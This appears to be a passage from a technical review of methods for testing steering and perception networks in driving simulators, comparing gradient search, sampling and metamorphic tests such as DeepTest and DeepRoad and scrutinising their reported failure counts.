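The images that the object classifiers misclassified also showed no clear pattern in the camera and lighting parameters. An engineer could use these parameters to render each failure again, but they wouldn't suggest a cause as "clear sky at 2 pm" did for TaxiNet. Scene parameters make a failure easy to describe, but they explain it only if failures cluster in a recognisable condition.

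Madan and colleagues had a differentiable renderer and still preferred CMA-ES, because gradient descent struggled to find errors with so few parameters.

### Tests of current driving models

These networks all date from 2021 or earlier, so their failure percentages don't describe current systems. Newer work has applied the methods to more capable systems. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) evolved driving scenarios together with changes such as new weather, and found more violations in the InterFuser driving system than its baseline searches did. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) reports that UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end models, drove well in ordinary traffic but much worse when surrounding vehicles behaved adversarially.

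*Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) tests six recent learned driving agents and a rule-based expert in CARLA, varying one scene parameter at a time instead of using an optimizer. In one test, two parked cars reduce the free width of the road from 3.64 metres to zero in twelve steps, and each agent attempts each width with three different traffic seeds. The tested car is 1.84 metres wide, and a gap counts as passable at 2.30 metres or more, which leaves room for mirrors and a safety margin.

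Four of the twelve widths were too narrow, which gives 12 blocked runs per agent. Two learned agents, TFv6 and TF++, stopped in all 12, and HiP-AD stopped in 11. SimLingo and BridgeDrive hit the parked cars in all 12. CARLA's usual driving score obscures this difference because it multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, so an agent can score higher by forcing its way through. SimLingo averaged 52.2 points on the blocked widths, while the agents that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. A searcher that minimised this score would often favour runs in which another agent correctly stopped over SimLingo's collisions.

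Bulat and colleagues therefore counted a run as a success if the agent passed cleanly when it could or stopped when it couldn't, then averaged the success rates for the two cases. A program that always stops gets 0.5. The expert scored 0.74, and TFv6, the best learned agent, scored 0.60. Agents that stopped reliably at a blocked road still rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic when turning left, so success along one parameter was a poor predictor of success along another.

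### Reproducing a failure and ruling out worse ones

A successful search returns a specific scene, such as one with a free width of 2.07 metres or one with clear weather at 2 pm. An engineer can run it again, vary one parameter and check whether a repair works. But Bulat and colleagues found that repeating the same scene with the same random seed in CARLA doesn't reproduce a run exactly. They treat each outcome as probabilistic and look for the width at which an agent's chance of going ahead, or of passing cleanly, crosses one half. An engineer may therefore need to repeat a failing scene several times before trying to fix the failure.

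Like a gradient attack, the search cannot prove that no worse failure exists. It can also miss ordinary failures if its focus is narrow. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) concentrated on critical combinations of distance and speed, and notes that normal test cases would have revealed a surprising behaviour that this approach was not designed to find.

For small networks, a proof is sometimes possible. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained four steering networks in CARLA, with between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons. They rendered each stretch of road twice from the same camera position, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or under a low sun. They then considered every blend of the two images:

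x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

The program passes the whole range of s through the network's layers and calculates limits that the steering cannot exceed. These limits also hold for all the values between tests. One network would have passed a check of only the rendered conditions, even though its worst steering error came at an intermediate strength.

The method needs the network's weights, and its guarantee covers only blends at the camera positions that Ghalan and colleagues rendered. An equal blend of a daytime and a night-time picture may not match anything a camera would see at dusk. The method could not handle rain because CARLA draws it differently from moment to moment. Ghalan and colleagues compare one calculation over 133 camera positions with 10¹³³ test combinations, but that figure assumes the strength of an effect such as fog can differ at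 every position. If the fog stays the same along the road, testing ten strengths takes ten laps, although those laps would not test the strengths in between, which the proof covers.

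## Sending gradients through the renderer

CARLA outputs images without derivatives, but some renderers output both. With a differentiable renderer, a tester can follow a gradient, as in a pixel attack, to find a sun angle or camera position instead of pixel noise.

By the chain rule, the steering angle's rate of change with one scene parameter θⱼ is

∂f/∂θⱼ = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ) · (∂xᵢ/∂θⱼ)

The first factor is the image gradient from the pixel attacks. The second is the renderer's derivative, the rate at which pixel i changes with θⱼ. The error has the same gradient as the steering angle if the output is to the right of the reference angle y, and the opposite sign if it is to the left.

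### A two-parameter example

Suppose an image has only three pixels, which show tarmac, a lane marking and the verge. In full sunlight and clear air their values are s = (0.2, 0.9, 0.3). The scene parameters are the strength of the sunlight, b, and the fog density, g, both between 0 and 1. Fog has a brightness of 0.8 and replaces a share g of every pixel:

xᵢ = (1 − g) · b · sᵢ + 0.8 · g

Let the network be f(x) = 0.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ + 0.2x₃, and start from b = 0.8 and g = 0.25.

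| | Tarmac | Lane marking | Verge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Image gradient, ∂f/∂x | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Change with sunlight, ∂x/∂b = (1 − g) · s | 0.15 | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| Change with fog, ∂x/∂g = 0.8 − b · s | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

The output is −0.24, a gentle left turn. Multiplying the image gradient by each of the last two rows and adding up gives

∂f/∂b = 0.060 − 0.405 + 0.045 = −0.30

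∂f/∂g = 0.256 − 0.048 + 0.112 = 0.32

If the driver steered at −0.30, the error is 0.06, within the tolerance of 0.10. The network already steers too far right, so the search reduces sunlight and adds fog to push it further right. According to the gradient, changing each parameter by 0.1, to b = 0.7 and g = 0.35, should raise the output by 0.062. It actually rises by 0.058, to −0.182, because thicker fog hides part of the change in sunlight. The error is now 0.118, which exceeds the tolerance, so the network fails.

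One backward pass through the network and the renderer gives the derivatives for all the scene parameters, even though a real image has tens of thousands of pixel values. With an ordinary renderer, the tester can change each parameter slightly, render again and measure the difference. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) describes trying both methods on six numbers that set an object's position and orientation. Measuring differences takes at least six extra images per step in that case, and 35 for 35 parameters.

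### Edges, categories and uneven error surfaces

Changing the fog or sunlight changes every pixel smoothly, but moving an object can make a pixel's value jump. Suppose a white car with a pixel value of 0.9 stands on a road with a value of 0.2. If the car moves by a millimetre, nearly every pixel stays the same, but a pixel at the car's edge may jump from 0.2 to 0.9. The derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so the gradient gives no information about where to move the car. Differentiable renderers avoid this by treating an edge pixel as a mixture of car and road. If the car covers a tenth more of the pixel, the value rises by 0.07. Redner, a ray-tracing renderer, takes extra samples along object edges to calculate such changes.

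The type of weather has no derivative, so the simplest remedy is to run a separate gradient search for each type. This multiplies the computation by the number of types.

Exact derivatives can still lead to a poor result if the error surface has many local optima or large flat areas. *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* (2020) uses gradient descent, without any neural network, to try to recover a coloured cube's orientation from a picture. With random starting orientations, the average error was 48.62 degrees. Searching for a good starting orientation without gradients before using gradient descent reduced it to 22.49 degrees. Adding random jumps between orientations in which the cube has the same outline reduced it further, to 2.61 degrees.

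### Camera angles and misclassified objects

*Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) compared gradient search with sampling on image classifiers, not steering networks. Jain and colleagues used Redner to render 3,670 test images of objects from twelve classes, such as cars, buses and aeroplanes. The gradient searches changed the camera angle and the points that define the object's surface. They adapted two attacks: iterated FGSM (a version of projected gradient descent) and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which balances the size of the change against the error it causes. Each search took five steps.

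For comparison, they drew five camera angles per object, either at random or by Halton sampling, and kept a misclassified image if there was one. They sampled over a wide range of 0.75 radians (43 degrees) in either direction and a narrow range of 0.3 radians (17 degrees), without changing the object's shape. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy on the resulting images, so lower numbers mean a more successful search.

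| Search | Camera angle and shape | Camera angle only |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.485 | 0.543 |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.529 | 0.615 |
| Projected gradient | 0.657 | 0.741 |
| Random, wide range | not tried | 0.582 |
| Halton, wide range | not tried | 0.274 |
| Random, narrow range | not tried | 0.830 |
| Halton, narrow range | not tried | 0.757 |

VGG-16's accuracy on the unmodified images was 0.986.

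The wide range is the fairer comparison because the gradient searches could also make large changes to the camera parameters. Iterated FGSM changed each parameter by 0.15 per step, so five steps could move it 0.75 from the start, which equals the limit of the wide range if the units are radians. Projected gradient could move it by up to 1.0, and Carlini-Wagner by up to roughly 1.5. When all the methods varied only the camera angle, random sampling over the wide range did more damage than two of the three gradient searches, and Halton sampling did far more than any of them.

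The gap between random and Halton sampling is suspiciously large, since both drew five angles from the same range. Cars account for more than half of it. VGG-16 recognised 43.6% of cars after random sampling but only 1.7% after Halton sampling. This may be because the Halton sequence restarted for every object. Every car would then have been rendered from the same five angles, and a single angle from which cars look odd could have made VGG-16 misclassify nearly all of them.

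With the settings Jain and colleagues used, sampling took less computation than gradient search. They call sampling inefficient because it needs five trials to produce one useful image, but each gradient search also rendered an image at each of its five steps and had to compute a gradient as well.

Halton sampling also lowered accuracy more than the gradient methods did on ResNet-50, another image classifier. Jain and colleagues tripled the gradient methods' camera steps for this network, so iterated FGSM could turn the camera by up to 129 degrees. Iterated FGSM lowered accuracy from 0.997 to 0.468, while Halton sampling within 43 degrees lowered it to 0.383. Jain and colleagues write that iterated FGSM did the most damage to ResNet-50, but this is true only among the gradient methods.

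Retraining on the failures raised VGG-16's accuracy against new Carlini-Wagner attacks from 0.483 to between 0.797 and 0.879, depending on which search had supplied the training images. ResNet-50 improved less consistently, and one retrained version scored 0.331 against new projected-gradient attacks, compared with 0.612 for the original network. Jain and colleagues do not report retraining on sampled images, so these results don't show that the improvement required gradients.

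They also attacked a network that detects vehicles in synthetic street scenes. Changing one parameter at a time, such as the weather or the cars' colour, lowered its detection score from 99.4 to 98.2 at worst. Moving, rotating and reshaping the cars at the same time lowered it to 65.9. They ran no sampling baseline on this task, although gradients should help most when searching over many parameters at once.

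### Rotations and shifts

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested image classifiers by varying only three parameters: rotation of up to 30 degrees, and horizontal and vertical shifts of up to about 10% of the image. The "renderer" here only transforms an existing picture, and it blends neighbouring pixels so that the derivatives exist, which means that missing derivatives would not explain a failure of gradient search in this setting.

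The gradient search took 200 steps from a random start. The grid search tried all 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 rotations. A third method, worst-of-10, drew ten random combinations and kept the one on which the network did worst. The table shows the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNet).

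| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random combination | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On both sets of photographs, 200 gradient steps reduced performance about as much as a single random combination. If a backward pass takes as much compute as a forward pass, those 200 steps take as much as testing 400 images, or forty times as much as worst-of-10.

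Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation and shift. They found many low peaks for the photographs, where gradient ascent gets stuck, and large flat areas for the digits, where it barely moves. Peaks are less of a problem in pixel attacks. Earlier experiments found that the peaks there have similar heights, so it matters little which one the search reaches.

The number of parameters also determines how much computation a gradient saves. For a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, it gives 49,152 derivatives at once, which would otherwise take 49,152 additional images to estimate. A rotation and a shift have only three parameters between them, so three additional images would be enough. With so few parameters, a tester can cover the whole space, as in DeepXplore's brightness search, where 51 images are enough for one seed.

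A grid can still miss a failure between its points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that a finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly more than a coarser one. This suggests that a moderate grid comes close to the true worst case for these parameters.

### Painted rectangles in a driving simulator

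Yang and colleagues made the closest comparison on driving. They looked for painted rectangles that would make a CARLA steering network leave its path, on 40 stretches of virtual road. Each rectangle has four shape parameters (width, length, sideways position and rotation) and three for its colour, so one black rectangle has four parameters and five coloured ones have 35. The baseline was Boloor and colleagues' Bayesian optimization, the method that produced the black lines on the road.

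During the search, Yang and colleagues replaced CARLA with a much simpler renderer:

1. They recorded three drives along the unpainted road: a normal one, one with small random deviations to the left and one with deviations to the right.
2. They ran further simulations with calibration marks and plain colours, to learn where a point on the road appears in each frame and how its colour looks there. Steps 1 and 2 took 61 simulator runs.
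3. To test a pattern, their program pastes it into the recorded frames with the right perspective and colour.
4. The network steers on these frames, and the program computes the gradient of the steering change with respect to the rectangles' parameters.

The pasted rectangles have hard edges, so the program approximates the derivatives of pixel values with respect to the shape parameters. Suppose a pixel shows road (0.3) when a rectangle is 40 units wide and paint (0.9) when it is 50 units wide. The program treats the change as gradual, with a derivative of 0.6 ÷ 10, or 0.06 per unit of width. The network still receives the frame rendered at the actual width.

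Each gradient search used 1,000 steps, divided among four random starts, and took up to 2.5 hours. Bayesian optimization used 1,000 simulated drives and took 7 to 25 hours. Yang and colleagues then ran the patterns from both searches in CARLA and measured the car's average distance from its normal path, in the simulator's units.

| Rectangles | Parameters | Bayesian optimization | Gradient search | Roads where gradient search did at least as well |
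|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black | 4 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 53% |
| 1 | 7 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 45% |
| 2 | 14 | 0.79 | 1.13 | 70% |
| 3 | 21 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 78% |
| 4 | 28 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 90% |
| 5 | 35 | 0.84 | 1.33 | 82% |

Gradient search and Bayesian optimization are nearly tied with one rectangle, but gradient search is clearly better with two or more. Adding rectangles can't reduce the largest possible deviation, because two identical rectangles on top of each other look like one. Yet Bayesian optimization did worse with four rectangles than with one, so it must have missed better four-rectangle patterns.

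The recorded deviations were important because a car that starts to swerve sees the road from a new angle and often corrects itself, and a pattern optimized only for the normal path doesn't allow for this. With five rectangles and other traffic on the road, patterns based on three recorded drives produced an average infraction penalty of 6.65, compared with 4.17 for patterns based on one drive and 4.73 for Bayesian optimization. On this scale, crossing a lane boundary counts for 2 points and hitting another vehicle counts for 6.

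The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of gradients. The gradient search used pasted frames, which take little compute, while Bayesian optimization ran a full simulated drive for every trial. A search without gradients could also have used pasted frames and tried many more than 1,000 patterns in the time it saved. Most of the difference in running time therefore comes from the simpler renderer. The growing gap in deviation is better evidence for gradients, since both searches had 1,000 iterations.

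### From game engines to learned renderers

In *RenderBender*, Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 28 works on attacks that use differentiable rendering. Fifteen change an object's texture, seven change its shape and five change its position or orientation, but only two change the lighting and one changes the camera's properties. They attribute the shortage of lighting attacks to a lack of tools for controlling light realistically across a whole scene. Most of the attacks target image classifiers and object detectors. This research therefore provides little evidence about the sun angles and fog densities that driving tests usually vary.

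One result in the survey also shows that a gradient can be unnecessary. *Strike (with) a Pose* reports that an image classifier misclassified objects in 97% of their possible poses, though it recognised the same objects in their usual pose. A tester who picks poses at random would almost always find an error within two tries.

Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, present UNDREAM, which combines a realistic simulator with a differentiable renderer. Unreal Engine, the game engine that CARLA is built on, produces the image. Mitsuba, the differentiable renderer, holds a copy of the camera and the attacked object in the same positions, and passes the gradient from the image back to the object's surface pattern. UNDREAM uses this gradient to update the pattern, puts the new pattern into Unreal Engine, and repeats the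 process. Because the gradient is computed on Mitsuba's version of the scene, its accuracy depends on how closely the two renderers match.

UNDREAM lets the user choose the weather and light but optimizes only surface patterns. Phute and colleagues tested it on classification and object detection, not steering. The attacks lowered classification accuracy from 100% to 33% with a perturbation limit of 50, apparently on the 0-to-255 scale, and to 9.5% with a limit of 255, which allows any pattern. The detection figures are inconsistent, with a final score of 6.9% in the text but a lowest score of 14.3% in the results table.

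Other recent attacks use Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs. The blobs overlap gradually, which makes the image easier to differentiate. *R-PGA* (2026) uses a version with adjustable lighting to design camouflage that hides cars from detectors, and *AdvMTO* (2026) uses splatting to design objects that disrupt three-dimensional detection. Attacks can also use splatting without gradients from the detector. In *ComplicitSplat* (2025), the attacker has no access to the detector's weights, but renders views of a reconstructed scene, edits some of them with a generative model and fits the scene to the edited views.

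Some researchers search the inputs of a generative network instead of the scene itself. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025), a generator turns a list of random numbers into a poster that resembles the road surface. The gradient runs from a 3D detector through the rendered scene and the generator to those numbers. The search keeps the numbers close to their starting values, in effect within a norm ball, so that the poster still looks like road. There are few of these numbers compared with pixels, but they don't have names such as "fog" or "sun angle", so they don't help an engineer describe the failure.

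Learned video generators can produce more realistic traffic scenes, but searching them takes a lot of compute. *Challenger* (2025) combines generated traffic movements with one of these generators to create difficult driving videos. *SafeGen* (2026) uses a vision-language model to pick a dangerous moment and a video generator to fill in the events leading up to it.

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) wanted gradients from the driving model but judged it infeasible to send them through a video generator, because rendering one 5.4-second clip from six cameras takes about 1.4 GPU-hours and an attack needs about sixty clips. To search without images, they copied the last stage of the driving model, which plans the path, and trained a small network to feed it the positions of vehicles and lanes directly. The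 gradient runs from a collision objective through this substitute to another car's acceleration and steering at every time step.

Finding 50 dangerous scenes took about 30 GPU-hours, and rendering them took another 70. Seyam and colleagues estimate that a search without gradients would need about 4,300 GPU-hours if it rendered every candidate. As in Yang and colleagues' comparison, such a search could also use the faster substitute for the renderer, so the saving comes mainly from avoiding the renderer.

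Retraining a planner called DiffusionDrive on the 50 scenes reduced its collision rate from 37.5% to 19.2% on a benchmark of dangerous encounters. Leaving out the images did little harm there, because the planner had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions. But the method could not find a failure caused by fog or a low sun, since neither appears in a list of vehicle positions.

### Choosing a search by the number of parameters

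In these comparisons, sampling or a grid works better with a few parameters, and gradients work better with dozens. In Yang and colleagues' tests, gradients became the better method somewhere between seven and fourteen parameters, but this is not a general threshold. They compared gradients with only one other method, and the threshold might shift with CMA-ES or a simulator that needs less compute. The seven-line Scenic program has six continuous parameters, so a tester would probably lose little by using CARLA and a search without gradients. With more parameters, the cube experiment suggests sampling first to find a promising scene, then improving it with gradients.

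The table gives the access needed for gradient search. The other searches are all black-box.

| Test | Number of parameters | Access needed for gradients | Cost per step | Better searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shift (Engstrom and colleagues) | 3 | Network weights | Gradient: one forward and one backward pass. Grid: one forward pass | Grid |
| Camera angle (Jain and colleagues) | A few angles | Network weights and a differentiable renderer | Gradient: one image and a backward pass. Sampling: one image | Halton sampling |
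| One painted rectangle (Yang and colleagues) | 4 to 7 | Network weights and calibrated recordings | Gradient: pasted frames and a backward pass. Bayesian optimization: a simulated drive | Nearly tied |
| Two to five rectangles (Yang and colleagues) | 14 to 35 | Same as for one rectangle | Same as for one rectangle | Gradients |
| Another car's movements (Seyam and colleagues) | Two per time step | Weights of the planning stage | Gradient: one pass through the substitute and back. Search with the real planner: about 1.4 GPU-hours | Gradients, by estimated cost only |
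| Surface pattern (Phute and colleagues) | Every colour value in the pattern | Network weights and a matching Mitsuba scene | Gradient: one Unreal Engine rendering job and a backward pass | Gradients likely, but no comparison |

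## Metamorphic tests and what their failure counts measure

A tester can also skip the search, apply the same list of changes to every seed image, and count how often the network steers wrongly. Tian and colleagues built DeepTest, which works mostly this way, and reported thousands of failures in three entries from the Udacity challenge. The networks date from 2016, so the counts are only of historical interest, but later tests of the same kind raise the same problems of interpretation.

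The three entries are Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which finished second, third and sixth. Rambo combines three convolutional networks and takes the differences between three consecutive frames as input. Chauffeur extracts features from the last 100 frames and passes them to a recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next. Epoch processes one image at a time. Its trained weights were not public, so Tian and colleagues trained it from the published instructions.

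### Nine transformations and a fixed grid

DeepTest has nine transformations. Seven of them are simple, and each has ten fixed strengths:

| Transformation | Effect | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Adds a constant to every pixel value | 10 to 100 |
| Contrast | Multiplies every pixel value by a constant | 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Translation | Shifts the image along both axes | 10 to 100 pixels |
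| Scaling | Enlarges the image | 1.5 to 6 times |
| Shear | Slants the image horizontally | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Rotation | Turns the image | 3 to 30 degrees |
| Blur | Smooths neighbouring pixels together | Ten filter settings |

The other two are fog and rain, which Tian and colleagues added with filters from Adobe Photoshop.

Each seed image therefore gives 70 simple variants. The grid brightens images but never darkens them, so it would have missed DeepXplore's guard-rail failure, which appeared on a darker copy.

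DeepTest also combines transformations, using neuron coverage to decide which combinations to keep:

1. Take an image from a stack that starts with the seeds.
2. Pick two transformations and a random strength for each. If a transformation has recently succeeded, use it as the first of the two.
3. Apply both to the image and run the network.
4. If the new image activates neurons that no earlier image did, save it and put it on top of the stack.
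5. After a set number of unsuccessful attempts, drop the image and take the next one.

The search is greedy, meaning it accepts every improvement immediately and never reconsiders it. It puts each saved image on top of the stack, so it usually transforms that image again next, and the distortions accumulate.

Contrary to this description, the Chauffeur script published with *DeepTest* restores the original image before applying the second transformation, so the two never act together in one attempt. Transformations combine only when the search returns to an image it has already saved. The script also takes its 100 seeds from a single stretch of about 1,000 frames, or roughly 50 seconds of driving.

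### The steering error that the relation permits

The simplest relation would require the same steering angle before and after a transformation. Tian and colleagues used a looser one:

(label − new angle)² ≤ λ · MSE

The label is the angle the driver chose for the seed image, and the new angle is the network's output on the transformed image. MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ sets how much more error the tester will accept. Taking the square root of both sides gives a tolerance τ of √(λ · MSE).

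This is closer to a comparison with a human label than to a usual metamorphic relation, because it doesn't use the network's output on the seed. A network that is already badly wrong on the seed therefore fails even if the fog doesn't change its output. A network can also pass when the fog moves its steering by nearly twice the tolerance, from just inside the tolerance on one side of the label to just inside it on the other.

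Tian and colleagues measured errors of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.10 for the three networks and labelled them mean squared errors. If that label is correct, the tolerance at λ = 5 is three to four and a half times as large as it would be if the figures were root mean squared errors. The table converts to degrees using their definition of 1 as 25 degrees.

| Network | Measured error | Tolerance if this is the root | Tolerance if this is the MSE |
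|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 0.05 | 0.11 (2.8°) | 0.50 (12.5°) |
| Chauffeur | 0.06 | 0.13 (3.4°) | 0.55 (13.7°) |
| Epoch | 0.10 | 0.22 (5.6°) | 0.71 (17.7°) |

The figures are almost certainly root mean squared errors. Udacity ranked entries by that measure, and the winner scored about 0.05. If Rambo's 0.05 were a mean squared error, its root would be 0.22, more than four times the winner's score, and Rambo could hardly have come second. Epoch's root mean squared error would be 0.32, worse than the 0.27 or so that a program would get by always steering straight ahead.

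The paper doesn't show which tolerance DeepTest applied. If the program squared the root before using it in the formula, the smaller tolerances are right. If it used 0.05 where the formula calls for the square of that number, the networks had to be wrong by 0.50 or more before a failure counted.

The conversion to degrees is doubtful too. The script that prepares the labels in *DeepTest* reads `steering_wheel_angle` from the car's recording and saves it unchanged, without dividing by 25. This supports the view that the labels are steering-wheel angles in radians. The smaller tolerances would then be 6.4, 7.7 and 12.8 degrees at the steering wheel, or about one degree or less at the front wheels.

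### How the counts change with λ

Raising λ lowers the count at very different speeds for different transformations. These totals cover all three networks:

| λ | Simple transformations | Fog | Rain | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

Tian and colleagues highlight λ = 5, where the total is 6,339. Their text swaps two of the figures, giving 4,448 for rain and 741 for fog, but both of their count tables agree with the figures here. The conclusion about simple transformations depends heavily on the choice of λ. Raising λ from 1 to 10 removes nearly all of those failures but only about half of the ones from guided search, so the guided images must often produce errors far above the tolerance.

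Some failures would occur without any transformation. If a network's errors on the original images followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of those images would violate the relation at λ = 1, 2.5% at λ = 5 and 0.16% at λ = 10. A count of failures on transformed images is therefore informative only when compared with the count for the same seed images before transformation, which Tian and colleagues do not report.

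The transformed images that violated the relation had a mean squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.035 for their seeds. But images count as violations only if their error is large, so their average error is bound to be large too and isn't independent evidence that the transformations caused the errors.

### Which network is worst?

At λ = 5, the failures divide among the networks as follows:

| Network | Simple | Rain | Fog | Guided search | Total |
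|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 152 | 650 | 201 | 89 | 1,092 |
| Epoch | 129 | 64 | 135 | 65 | 393 |
| Rambo | 49 | 27 | 4,112 | 666 | 4,854 |

The Rambo network's failures in fog make up 65% of the total, so the "thousands of erroneous behaviours" are largely a single finding about that network, repeated over thousands of similar frames.

The cause may be that Rambo's input is the differences between consecutive frames. Brightening every frame by the same amount mostly cancels out, and Rambo has only 15 brightness failures. Fog would cancel less well if the Photoshop filter drew a new pattern for each frame. The differences would then consist largely of changes in the pattern, which real fog would not produce. Tian and colleagues don't say whether the pattern varied, so this is a guess.

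Epoch has by far the fewest failures, although its error on ordinary images is the largest. Its tolerance is also the largest, because the relation sets it as a multiple of each network's own error. If the smaller tolerances apply, an output that misses the label by 0.15 counts as a failure for Rambo and Chauffeur but not for Epoch. A developer could lower the number of failures by making the network worse on clear images. The counts can show which transformations a network handles poorly, but they cannot be used to rank networks unless all of them have the same tolerance.

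### A filter that removes the worst transformations

The relation assumes that the driver's original angle is still about right after the transformation. This is false for a rotation of 30 degrees, so Tian and colleagues excluded some settings of the simple transformations from the count. They kept a setting only if

|MSE of the transformed images − MSE of the originals| ≤ ε

where ε is a threshold, 0.03 in the counts above. The filter has an awkward side effect. If the network's average error rises sharply, the filter cannot tell whether the transformation has changed the correct angle or the network has simply failed.

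Epoch has an error of 0.10, so its mean squared error is 0.01. At λ = 5, an image fails when its squared error exceeds 0.05. If there are 1,000 seed images, and brightening by 50 raises the squared error to 0.06 on half of them and leaves it at 0.01 on the rest, the average is 0.035. That is close enough to 0.01 for the setting to pass the filter, and DeepTest reports 500 failures. If brightening by 100 raises the squared error to 0.06 on every image, the average is 0.06. That is too far from 0.01, so the filter removes the setting and DeepTest reports no failures.

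A blank entry in the results is therefore ambiguous. Tian and colleagues report no rotation failures for Chauffeur or Rambo, which could mean that the networks handled rotation well or that they handled it so badly that the filter discarded it. The failure count also depends heavily on ε. At λ = 5, widening ε from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the count from 95 to 641.

The filter does not apply to fog, rain or guided search. Tian and colleagues argue that fog and rain should not change the correct steering angle, and that guided images mix several transformations, so no single one can be removed. The fog count remains large partly because of this exemption.

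They also checked the 6,339 reported failures by hand and judged 130 of them, or 2%, to be false positives, where the steering was safe. The share was 8% for simple transformations, 6% for guided search, 3% for rain and under 1% for fog. They describe this check as subjective and approximate. It covers only outputs that DeepTest flagged, so it does not measure how many unsafe outputs passed.

### Looking for a denominator

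Calculating a failure rate from a count requires the number of images the network processed. Tian and colleagues do not give that number next to their failure counts, but a reader can partly reconstruct it from other parts of the paper.

Guided search reportedly generated 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. If the failures come from these same images, the networks failed on 35%, 29% and 77% of them, respectively.

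For the simple transformations, the paper describes one set of 7,000 images from 100 seeds and another of 70,000 from 1,000 seeds. The smaller set can't be the source of the reported failures, because three networks could produce at most 21,000 failures on it and the paper reports 23,391 at λ = 1. The larger set gives 210 combinations of network, transformation and strength, each with 1,000 images. At least 24 of these combinations must have passed the filter to produce 23,391 failures. The total number of tests is therefore between 24,000 and 210,000, so the 330 failures at λ = 5 represent a failure rate between 0.16% and 1.4%.

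Even the top of that range is below the 2.5% failure rate expected for untouched images if steering errors follow a bell curve. Real errors may not, but the 330 failures alone are weak evidence that the simple transformations harm these networks.

The number of foggy and rainy images tested can't be recovered. Rambo must have processed at least 4,112 foggy images, and its failure rate on them could be anything up to 100%.

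Retraining gives clearer evidence about the weather. Epoch's error was 0.10 on ordinary images, 0.18 in fog and 0.13 in rain, so both filters made its steering worse on average. Tian and colleagues added a random 66% of the foggy and rainy images to the training data and tested on the remaining 34%. The error fell to 0.10 in fog and 0.07 in rain. The random split probably exaggerates these improvements, because it puts nearly identical neighbouring frames from one drive in both the training and test sets.

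### Snow and rain from a generative network

*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replaced the Photoshop filters with weather from a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other, one that generates images and one that classifies images as real or generated. DeepRoad's GAN, UNIT, learns from two collections of photographs, such as sunny roads and snowy roads, which don't need to show the same roads. It encodes an image from either collection into a shared internal description, then decodes that description in the style of the other collection.

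The sunny images came from Udacity, and the heavy snow and hard rain came from two YouTube videos, with 1,000 frames from each. DeepRoad then compares the network's output before and after the change of weather:

|f(x) − f(τ(x))| > bound

In this formula, τ(x) is the transformed image, not a tolerance. This is a metamorphic relation in the usual sense because the reference is the network's own earlier output. The bound is the same for every network, so comparisons between networks are fairer than in DeepTest.

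| Network | Weather | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | Snow | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Chauffeur | Snow | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Rwightman | Snow | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Autumn | Rain | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | Rain | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rwightman | Rain | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Rwightman changed its steering least at every bound, although Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above it in the Udacity challenge. The size of its lead over Chauffeur depends heavily on the bound. In rain, the two have nearly the same number of failures at 10 degrees, but at 40 degrees Chauffeur has 71 and Rwightman has none.

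Autumn's count in rain is the same at all four bounds, so every output that moved by more than 10 degrees also moved by more than 40. This looks more like a breakdown in the network's input than slightly worse steering. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no recurrent network to retain information from earlier frames. Another possible cause is that Autumn calculates optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, before it steers. UNIT converts each frame separately, so its raindrops and textures may flicker between frames and create false motion. Rambo, which often failed in DeepTest's fog, also depends on changes between frames.

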